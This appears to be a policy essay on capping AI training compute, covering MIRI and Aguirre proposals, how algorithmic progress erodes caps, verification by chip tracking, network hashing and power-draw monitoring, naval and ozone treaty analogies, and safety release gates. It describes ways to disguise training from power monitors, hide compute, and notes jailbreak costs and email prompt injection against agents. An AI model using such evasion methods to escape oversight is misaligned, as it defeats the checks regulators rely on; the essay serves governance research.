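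A permit system works as a cap for developers without a permit and as a threshold for the rest. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Sanders are promoting in Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to get federal permission. According to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, a new department would define advanced AI through an "adaptable and rolling threshold".

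### A cap at 10^24 and a cap at 10^27

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted an early treaty that would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Two proposals from 2025 specify caps that differ by a factor of a thousand. The cluster in the worked example would reach the lower cap in about seven hours and the higher one in about 290 days.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set the lower cap. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and their draft agreement has these main limits:

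| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run above 10^22 FLOP but below those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning linked chips with more power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

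The draft deliberately sets its main ban below the amount of compute developers had already used to train models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and the public could download many of them. No treaty could recall those models, so the draft lets people keep using them but forbids modifications that use more than 10^23 FLOP. As drafted, this limit applies to each run, so a developer could try to split a large modification into a series of smaller ones. However, every run above 10^22 FLOP would need the consent of an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse.

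A technical body could let projects it considered safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, exceed the main limit under supervision. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. They could also jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead.

Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, more than anyone had used as of March 2025. He would also limit how fast a model may run, to 10^20 FLOP a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. Developers would have to report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second. Nobody could exceed the caps without an international agreement to lift them. An international agency could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could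 prove their systems safe.

The high figure suits Aguirre's narrower purpose for the caps, which is to be a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that they are unlikely to stop AGI unless they are quite low. To discourage AGI, he relies on licences and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. Developers could avoid strict liability by keeping their compute to a tenth of the caps or less, or by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

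MIRI designed its cap for the models of 2025, and part of its reasoning is now out of date. The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's internal code. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could automate much of AI development, limits on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people used models.

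### How better algorithms erode the cap

Better algorithms raise the effective compute of a training run at the cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, effective compute at the same cap is three times as high after one year and nine times as high after two. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level within two years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute at a fixed cap after two years | Where a 10^26 cap would have to be by then |
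|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining in models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with wide uncertainty. Epoch's researchers also compared individual models directly and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but they consider that method unreliable.

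The highest figure in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold per year. The range describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025, including gains from the later stages of training. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant found a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop in cost reasonable, if maybe slightly high. Part of the gain may come from followers learning from larger models' outputs. That part would disappear if everyone obeyed a cap, because there would be no new larger models to learn from.

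Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the gain in what each FLOP achieves may come from better training data, not better algorithms. The gain weakens a cap whatever its source, but a ban on algorithm research meant to protect the cap would miss improvements in data.

With estimates this far apart, regulators would often set the wrong schedule. If they assumed a threefold gain and the actual gain was sixfold, effective compute at the cap would double every year despite their cuts. If they made the opposite mistake, it would halve every year, and the cap would soon forbid models weaker than those it had allowed at the start.

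Cheaper hardware lets more people afford a training run at the cap, but it does not change what that run can produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a given capability about 900-fold in five years, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $110,000.

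MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Approved runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an official list. Scher and colleagues admit that limiting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep a cap effective. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By their account, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A regulator who lowered the cap once a year could miss a change like that.

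### Compute outside the main training run

A developer can also get around a badly written cap by shifting computing power to kinds of training the cap doesn't count. Reinforcement learning, for example, takes computing power because the model has to attempt each task many times. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on text training and the same amount on reinforcement learning. A cap of 10^26 FLOP that counted only text training would allow the model, even though its total was 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft and Aguirre both count reinforcement learning as training.

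Models also perform better when they use more compute on each question, which a training cap does not limit. A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to produce one token. With 100 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and a million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as much.

Aguirre's speed limit is meant to cover use, but it is very loose. At 50 tokens a second per copy, the limit of 10^20 FLOP a second would allow one system to run about ten million copies of the same model at once. That many copies doing fast research could be dangerous even if training had stopped. A limit strict enough to prevent that would also restrict ordinary commercial services, unless regulators could tell research from customer use.

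Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, raises a similar problem because a small run can draw on a much larger one. Aguirre would add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, along with that of any earlier models that fed into it. The counting stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. This rule is fair in principle but hard to apply, because a company that buys outputs from a rival's model usually doesn't know how many FLOP went into it, and text on the web now comes partly from AI.

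Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had used distilled American models to train Kimi K3, on Nvidia servers in Thailand. If the allegation is true, a count of Moonshot's own FLOP would leave out much of the computing power behind its model.

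Aguirre's method also omits trial models that people train and then discard. A rich developer could therefore train dozens of models at the cap and release only the best.

### Who gains, and how much time

Critics object that a cap protects companies that are already ahead, but this depends on where regulators set it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, companies that had already trained models with more compute could keep selling them, while newcomers could not use that much compute to train their own. MIRI's restrictions on research would also keep newcomers from catching up through more efficient training methods. A cap above the present frontier would instead help followers catch up, because the leader would have to stop at the cap while they continued to scale up to it.

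Evidence also suggests that the absence of a cap favours incumbents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reconstructed the efficiency gains in language models up to 2023 and attributed 88% of them to the move from an older design to the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains in larger runs, so they have helped developers with the most computing power more than small developers. The 88% figure depends on assumptions about how results from small runs extend to large ones.

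This finding also bears on the objection that a cap merely redirects effort into algorithms. If the best ideas work only in large runs, a cap also slows algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise found that some improvements did little at small scale or even made results worse. But this pattern may not hold under a cap, because developers who could no longer scale up would have a strong incentive to look for ideas that work in small runs.

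Past trends give a rough idea of how much effort developers would have to redirect to efficiency to cancel out a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites estimates that, over ten years, training runs grew about ten-million-fold while efficiency improved more than ten-thousand-fold. That averages to about fivefold a year for the size of runs and 2.5-fold for efficiency, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 12.5-fold a year. If a cap had frozen the size of runs, effective compute would have grown only 2.5-fold a year, and developers would have needed nearly three years to make one year's progress. To offset the cap fully, they would have had to improve efficiency 12.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

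If efficiency now improves sixfold a year and runs would otherwise still grow fivefold, a fixed cap stretches a year's progress to just under two years. That is a shorter delay than a cap would have produced a few years ago. The delay would be shorter still if AI systems took over much of the work of finding better algorithms, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says might happen relatively early. A cap on all the computing power a developer uses for research therefore now looks more useful than a cap on single training runs, because it also limits experiments and the number of AI systems a company can run as researchers. AI Futures Project's 5% rule is a cap of this broader kind, but the group warns that a constant percentage delays progress mostly too early, while models are still fairly weak.

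Opponents also fear that enforcement would become oppressive. In 2023 OpenAI thought that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Aguirre disagrees, arguing that the cooperation of a handful of chip companies would be enough to enforce a cap. He is probably right at first, but OpenAI's worry becomes more realistic each year as efficiency gains let fewer chips do the same work. MIRI's draft would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a single H100 could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years, or after about a year and a half if it grew sixfold each year. Aguirre's stricter checks begin at about 1,000 H100s, which a single H100 could match after about six years, or four at the faster rate. His higher cap would postpone the surveillance, but only by allowing far more powerful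 models in the meantime.

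## Verifying a compute cap, and what naval and ozone limits show

To enforce a compute cap, inspectors must establish that registered chips stayed within the limit and that nobody has a large number of unregistered ones. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme that much later work builds on. Governments would track every AI chip from the factory onward and keep a directory of owners. Each chip would record traces of its computations. Inspectors would examine chips at random and require their owners to explain the records.

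Random sampling works because an inspector can detect a forbidden run by finding just one of the chips it used. If the run used 1% of the chips on the register, an inspector who checks 230 at random has only a 10% chance of missing it. If it used 0.01%, the inspector needs to check about 23,000 for the same assurance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible checks into six layers. One uses security features inside the chip. Two use separate devices, which read either the network traffic between chips or physical signals such as power draw. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer is meant to suffice alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Much of the hardware did not exist in 2025, and Baker and colleagues expected cheaters to get around the chip and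 sensor layers until research had gone much further. Their scheme also covers only thousands of chips working for months, and a training run at MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would need less than that.

### Counting chips and following them

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need and that only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at those plants could count every new chip, though no international body does this today. The inspectors would learn each plant's output and customers, which are commercial secrets, but nothing about anyone's models.

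Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. In the last section's example, 100,000 chips completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A million chips could complete ten such runs in the same time, or a thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP, although there is no evidence that a single owner has them.

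Smugglers add to the gap. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they typically import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time. Servers containing Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and on 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier.

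A server at a known place can help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip signs the reply with a signature that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delay. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates it as highly effective but new, and notes that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

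Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that helps an honest owner verify the identity and location of its chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the number in Epoch's count. Nvidia now intends to require some overseas cloud companies to use it for American government audits. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself.

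The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some form of location check compulsory. The check would show where a diverted chip had gone but would not let anyone switch the chip off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable, while Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In mid-November the Senate was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act.

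Location data reveals little about what a company is building. Even so, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. An international agreement would probably need servers and software that both sides could examine.

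The directory also has to record sites. Once data centres must be registered, any large unregistered site is a violation, whatever the chips there are doing, though inspectors still need other ways to find it. The United States already requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report on them twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald consider checks based on export paperwork weak, since companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership.

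### From 140 megawatts to 1.4

With cooling and other overhead, each chip in the worked example draws about 1.4 kilowatts. The table shows how this affects the detection of runs of different sizes. The fourth column shows how long a run would take at a site drawing 10 megawatts. Satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites smaller than roughly that. The last column shows how many chips an inspector must pick to have a 90% chance of finding one used in the 29-day run, assuming that every chip is on a register of 10 million and has an accurate record.

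| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power draw | Time at a 10-megawatt site | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 4 days | 23,000 |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 MW | 41 days | 2,300 |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 MW | 13 months | 230 |
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW | 11 years | 22 |

Shavit's own estimate was less favourable because he assumed faster chips, which would let a cheat use fewer of them. He calculated that catching a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in the world within a month of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

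Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look out of place on a small building. At 1 megawatt, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, but the differences in cooling equipment make the result plausible. Satellite images reveal no trade secrets, and a government can take them without anyone's permission.

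Electricity records become less useful for smaller sites in much the same way. A constant load of 140 megawatts stands out, though a smelter might also draw that much, whereas a load of 1.4 megawatts is ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres draw at least 1 megawatt. An inspector would have to add hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges to that count. The inspector also needs the power company's cooperation, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the company's records.

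A cap of 10^27 FLOP is therefore fairly easy to police, since a cheat who stayed below the satellite limit would need 11 years to reach it. Reaching 10^26 would take just over a year, and 10^24 only four days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction: inspectors are very likely to know about large clusters, but violators may have small secret ones that no monitoring reaches. Deliberate concealment would make a cap harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

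The cap also becomes harder to police as regulators lower it to keep pace with better algorithms. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP falls by two-thirds each year to match a yearly tripling in algorithmic efficiency, a 29-day training run at the cap would draw only 16 megawatts after two years and 1.7 after four. Satellites and power records could help verify the original cap but would be of little use after four years.

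### What the chips have been doing

At a known site, inspectors can check serial numbers against the register and test that the chips work. The American agency that enforces export controls already makes such visits, though Avellar and Grunewald say it is underfunded and uses old technology. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of replacing smuggled servers with non-working replicas that carried copied labels. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A cheaper check is to tell an owner at short notice to send back a particular chip.

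Even an honest inspection of a company's data centre shows only which chips are present, not what they computed earlier. It also lets outsiders see the site's layout and equipment.

Under Shavit's proposal, a chip's built-in software would, at random moments, copy the part of the model it was holding and store a hash, a short code that can confirm a file is the original without revealing its contents. The owner would keep a full history of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. Without the owner having to hand the model over, inspectors would repeat a few stretches of the training on a computer cluster that both sides trusted and check that they led to the recorded model.

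This would catch a company that disguised a large run as several small ones. However, a rich and determined cheat could fool every known test of training histories. Many existing chips also lack the necessary security features. A record proves a violation only if the chip made it after the run had passed the limit, so Shavit's sampling reliably catches only runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator could allow for that by setting the inspection limit at half the real cap.

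Network records let inspectors verify a cap without trusting the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashes all the traffic. An inspector can later pick some of the hashes and have the owner supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. Both sides can observe the hashing, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built.

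The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building over the cables, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to watch for people carrying out storage drives. As of June 2026 the device was only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

Researchers have made the most progress with power sensors. Training alternates between phases that draw different amounts of current, in a pattern unlike that of a model answering questions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier told training, model use and other computing apart 97% of the time on models it had not seen. They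 then disguised the training in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Such a probe could expose more than the inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. A company would want strict limits on who could see the raw readings.

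*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach, also on one H200. Kimpson recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording the permitted work, the monitor could accept later training as normal. At the same false alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or act only when many chips trigger alarms together.

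One power meter for a whole building would be much simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a site where training produced a pulse in the power supply about once a second. Their detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs. Only one of eight disguises worked well, and after a day of observation the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model. These results are promising, but they come from simulated data centres, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

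A cap limits the amount of training, which power data shows less well. A second paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), measured how much work an operator could hide on Nvidia's older A100 chips without raising total energy use enough to arouse suspicion. The energy per calculation varies with the numbers and format a chip uses, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. One schedule hid work equal to 41% of the machine's declared capacity. Further checks, such as repeating the declared work under observation, reduced the most an operator could hide to 5.9%.

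Even 5.9% is a lot of compute at a large site. If the figure holds for 100,000 of the chips in the worked example, the operator could hide up to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year. That is enough for nearly two runs at a cap of 10^26 FLOP, or 190 at a cap of 10^24. The level of the cap therefore matters at registered sites as well as secret ones.

### People who talk

Hundreds of people may know about a large training run, and any of them could report it. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. The real chances are not independent, since whoever runs a secret project will choose loyal staff, but a smaller project still has fewer people who might report it.

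Whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors can't, such as an intention to cheat next year. They can also leak trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues favour confidential programmes that accept reports only about violations of the agreement. Such programmes need little new technology, and California's SB 53 already protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. That protection helps when a company cheats, but far less when an employee's own government is running the secret project. That employee would need a way to reach foreign inspectors and perhaps asylum.

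Interviews with staff are also possible now, but their reliability depends on how well people lie. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without anyone's consent. But a government may be unable to share its evidence with other countries without revealing its methods.

### Battleships and cruisers, 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets of battleships that would strain their budgets. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. The five countries scrapped dozens of ships and mostly stopped building new capital ships for ten years.

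The treaty had no inspectors. A battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, so nobody could easily hide an extra one. Extra weight was easier to hide, because the treaty counted a ship's tonnage without its fuel and other countries had to rely largely on what the builder declared. Japan and Italy built cruisers that exceeded the limit for each ship by 10% or more.

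Much of the competition also shifted to those cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. All five navies were soon building cruisers of about the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on numbers, and the United States, Britain and Japan did not cap their cruiser fleets until 1930. Japan and the United States then built large cruisers with 6-inch guns, which counted in a separate category. The American and Japanese navies had also converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers proved more important than battleships in the Second World War.

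A country could leave the treaty by giving two years' notice. Japan, whose naval leaders resented their country's lower ratio, did so in December 1934, and the limits ended for everyone two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old size limit, and concealed its size. The treaty imposed no penalty for leaving, so the only real disadvantage for Japan was that the United States, which had far more industry, was now free to build as well.

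### Ozone, from 1987

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It counts what each country produces, plus imports and minus exports, and weights each chemical by the damage it does. Fairly few companies made these chemicals, so governments could count what left the factories instead of inspecting every refrigerator.

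In 1987 governments first agreed to freeze CFC use and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They tightened the limits as chemical companies developed substitutes. In 1990 they agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got more time, as well as money from a common fund to help them switch.

Members also stopped buying the chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and later stopped selling to them. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and none has left.

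Some people cheated anyway. In the 1990s, smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action. Meanwhile, the chemical industry had moved partly to HFCs, which were legal and don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016, governments agreed to limit HFCs too.

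### The same questions for chips

Counting new AI chips would be like counting ozone-depleting chemicals, because few factories make the chips. A cap on training runs instead limits what people do with chips they are allowed to own. A similar ozone treaty would have let everyone keep any amount of CFCs and tried to detect their release. A limit on chip production or on each country's stock is therefore easier to check than a limit on runs, although it would not affect the 20 million chips in Epoch's count.

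Companies and governments could both cheat on a compute cap, as they could on CFC limits. Hidden CFC production eventually showed up in the air, regardless of what factories reported. A secret training run emits only heat, and at 1.4 megawatts that heat is hard to tell from a supermarket's, so a small violation might never be discovered unless someone talked.

Under a compute cap, developers would shift their effort to algorithms, data and the computing power they use after training, much as navies turned to cruisers when treaties limited battleships. Cruisers were at least weaker than the battleships they replaced, whereas a model trained in five years under the same fixed cap could be much stronger than any model today.

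New technology also makes a compute cap harder to enforce. CFC substitutes did the same job with less harm to the ozone layer, so governments could more easily tighten the limits over time. Better algorithms, by contrast, force regulators to keep lowering the cap, and each cut makes cheating harder to detect.

Leaving could carry a heavier penalty than it did in 1934. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which control most of the supply chain, could refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to any country outside the agreement, and few countries could find replacements. China would be harder to deter because it has its own supply chain and American export controls already keep many of the best chips from it. Threatening to withhold those chips would have little force. Offering to sell them to members might work better, much as the ozone fund attracted poorer countries.

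But a country could join, buy the chips and then leave. The naval treaty's two-year notice period gave other countries enough warning because a battleship took longer than that to build, whereas the 10^26 run in the worked example takes 29 days. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they connect. If an agreement used such licences and let them lapse when a country left, its chips would stop working. That would discourage countries from leaving, but it would also create the kind of remote control that Beijing already suspects. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, so that no single government could switch off another's chips.

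## How a shared safety benchmark can separate shipping first from shipping safely

A release gate is easier to enforce than a compute cap because a developer can't sell a model in secret, even if it may be able to hide the training run. The developer has to bring the model to the examiner before releasing it to customers.

Without a shared safety benchmark, customers can see how capable a model is and when it goes on sale, but not how carefully its maker checked it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that buyers can't adjust what they pay for a risk they can't assess. A developer that spends three extra months on safety therefore gets the same price as a careless rival and starts selling later. Regulators who can't measure the risk are likely to be too strict or too lenient.

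Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with faults that only the seller knows about. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small one in *When Life Gives You AI*. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the bad ones. This helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the market. So even a partial label can help buyers. But the participants were protecting themselves, and many of AI's harms fall on people who never chose the product (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

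Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Drug companies still compete to be first, but with a drug that passes its trials. A release gate would likewise reward the first AI developer whose model passes, so safety work would become part of winning the race.

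### The two laboratories take a test

In the two-laboratory game, each laboratory gets 7 for a tie, 10 for finishing first and 4 for finishing second, and each careless release lowers both payoffs by 2. Suppose neither laboratory may release a model until it passes a common test. Models built carefully always pass, and models built carelessly pass with probability p. A laboratory whose model fails does the safety work it skipped and ships second.

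If B is careful and A is careless, A earns 8 with probability p and 4 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 4 + 4p. If both are careful, A earns 7, so A does better by being careful as long as p is below 0.75.

If B is careless and A is careful, A gets 2 when B passes and 10 when B fails, for an average of 10 − 8p. If both are careless, there are four possible outcomes:

| A's model | B's model | Probability | A earns |
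|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | p² | 3 |
| Passes | Fails | p(1 − p) | 8 |
| Fails | Passes | p(1 − p) | 2 |
| Fails | Fails | (1 − p)² | 7 |

In the last row, both laboratories do the safety work and release together, later than they hoped. The average over the four rows is 7 − 4p. Care is better when 10 − 8p is greater than 7 − 4p, which again means that p is below 0.75.

Below that limit, both laboratories build carefully and earn 7 each, compared with 3 each without the test. Even a quite poor test can work, because the laboratories consider the odds before deciding how to build. At p = 0.9, both are careless again and earn 3.4 each.

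A bigger prize requires a better test. If first place were worth 20, second place 4 and a tie 12, the limit would drop to 0.57. But it never drops below 0.5 as long as a tie is worth the midpoint between first and second place. With even odds of finishing first or second, a careless laboratory does no better on average than one that is sure of a tie, and it still risks an accident.

Wrongly failing careful models weakens the gate slightly. If one in five careful models failed and then shipped late, the limit would be about 0.71. Repeated attempts weaken the gate more. If a careless laboratory has time for three independent tries before its rival is ready, the gate works only if each try has less than a 37% chance of passing. An examiner would need to limit the attempts or change the questions each time.

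The gate deters carelessness only if a laboratory that fails loses its place. Suppose A is so far ahead that it can fail, do the missing work and still release alongside a careful B. Failing then earns 7 instead of 4, and carelessness averages 7 + p, which beats care whenever p is above zero. The gate still catches some bad models, but it gives A no reason to be careful. A laboratory that is behind is easier to deter, because it has no lead to make up for a failure. That could be valuable, because *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found more unsafe choices among players who were behind. But the experiment didn't include a gate, and the paper left such remedies to later work.

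Both laboratories would vote for a test with p below 0.75, since it raises their earnings from 3 to 7. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who helped develop the market-size model of the AGI race, similarly argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. A company's support for a gate is therefore only weak evidence that the gate favours that company.

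### Four uses of the same test

| Use | What a failed model loses | What the use needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published rating | Customers who care about the result | Buyers who would suffer from the fault themselves |
| Condition for purchase or insurance | Contracts that require a pass | Large buyers or insurers that refuse exceptions |
| Legal release gate | The whole market | A law, and an examiner with power to refuse |
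| Trigger or exit of a pause | Time, for every developer | Prior agreement, and results that reach rivals |

Public ratings of AI models already exist. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how well their safeguards resist universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with most harmful requests in a whole field, such as biological weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000 of spending. On 1 December the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a wider tracker with 17 benchmarks.

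Ratings like these should work best for faults that hurt the customer. A bank that uses an AI agent has a selfish reason to buy a model that resists hidden instructions, because a stranger's email could otherwise take control of the agent. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help somebody else make a virus. Publishing scores for how well models refuse such requests may even help attackers, who can look up which model is easiest to break.

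A large buyer can go further and refuse any model that has not passed the benchmark. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but acknowledges that a certificate changes little unless buyers, regulators and investors act on it. A government department that required a pass would immediately create demand for certified models.

Insurers can do something similar by charging more for an untested model. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) notes that firms disclose their professional insurance terms when they bid for contracts, so buyers learn indirectly what the insurer thinks. The drawback, in the paper's model, is that a firm gains less from its own certificate when buyers already know the insurer's view. Insurance is also weakest against the largest risks. Askell and colleagues observe that a harm can be too large for a company or its insurer to cover, and premiums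 don't reflect damage the policy excludes.

A law that requires models to pass a safety benchmark before release keeps failed models off the market whether or not buyers care about the result. Requirements that companies set for themselves are weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised safety framework allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That exception makes sense for a single company, but if every company had it, the first careless release would allow all the others to follow.

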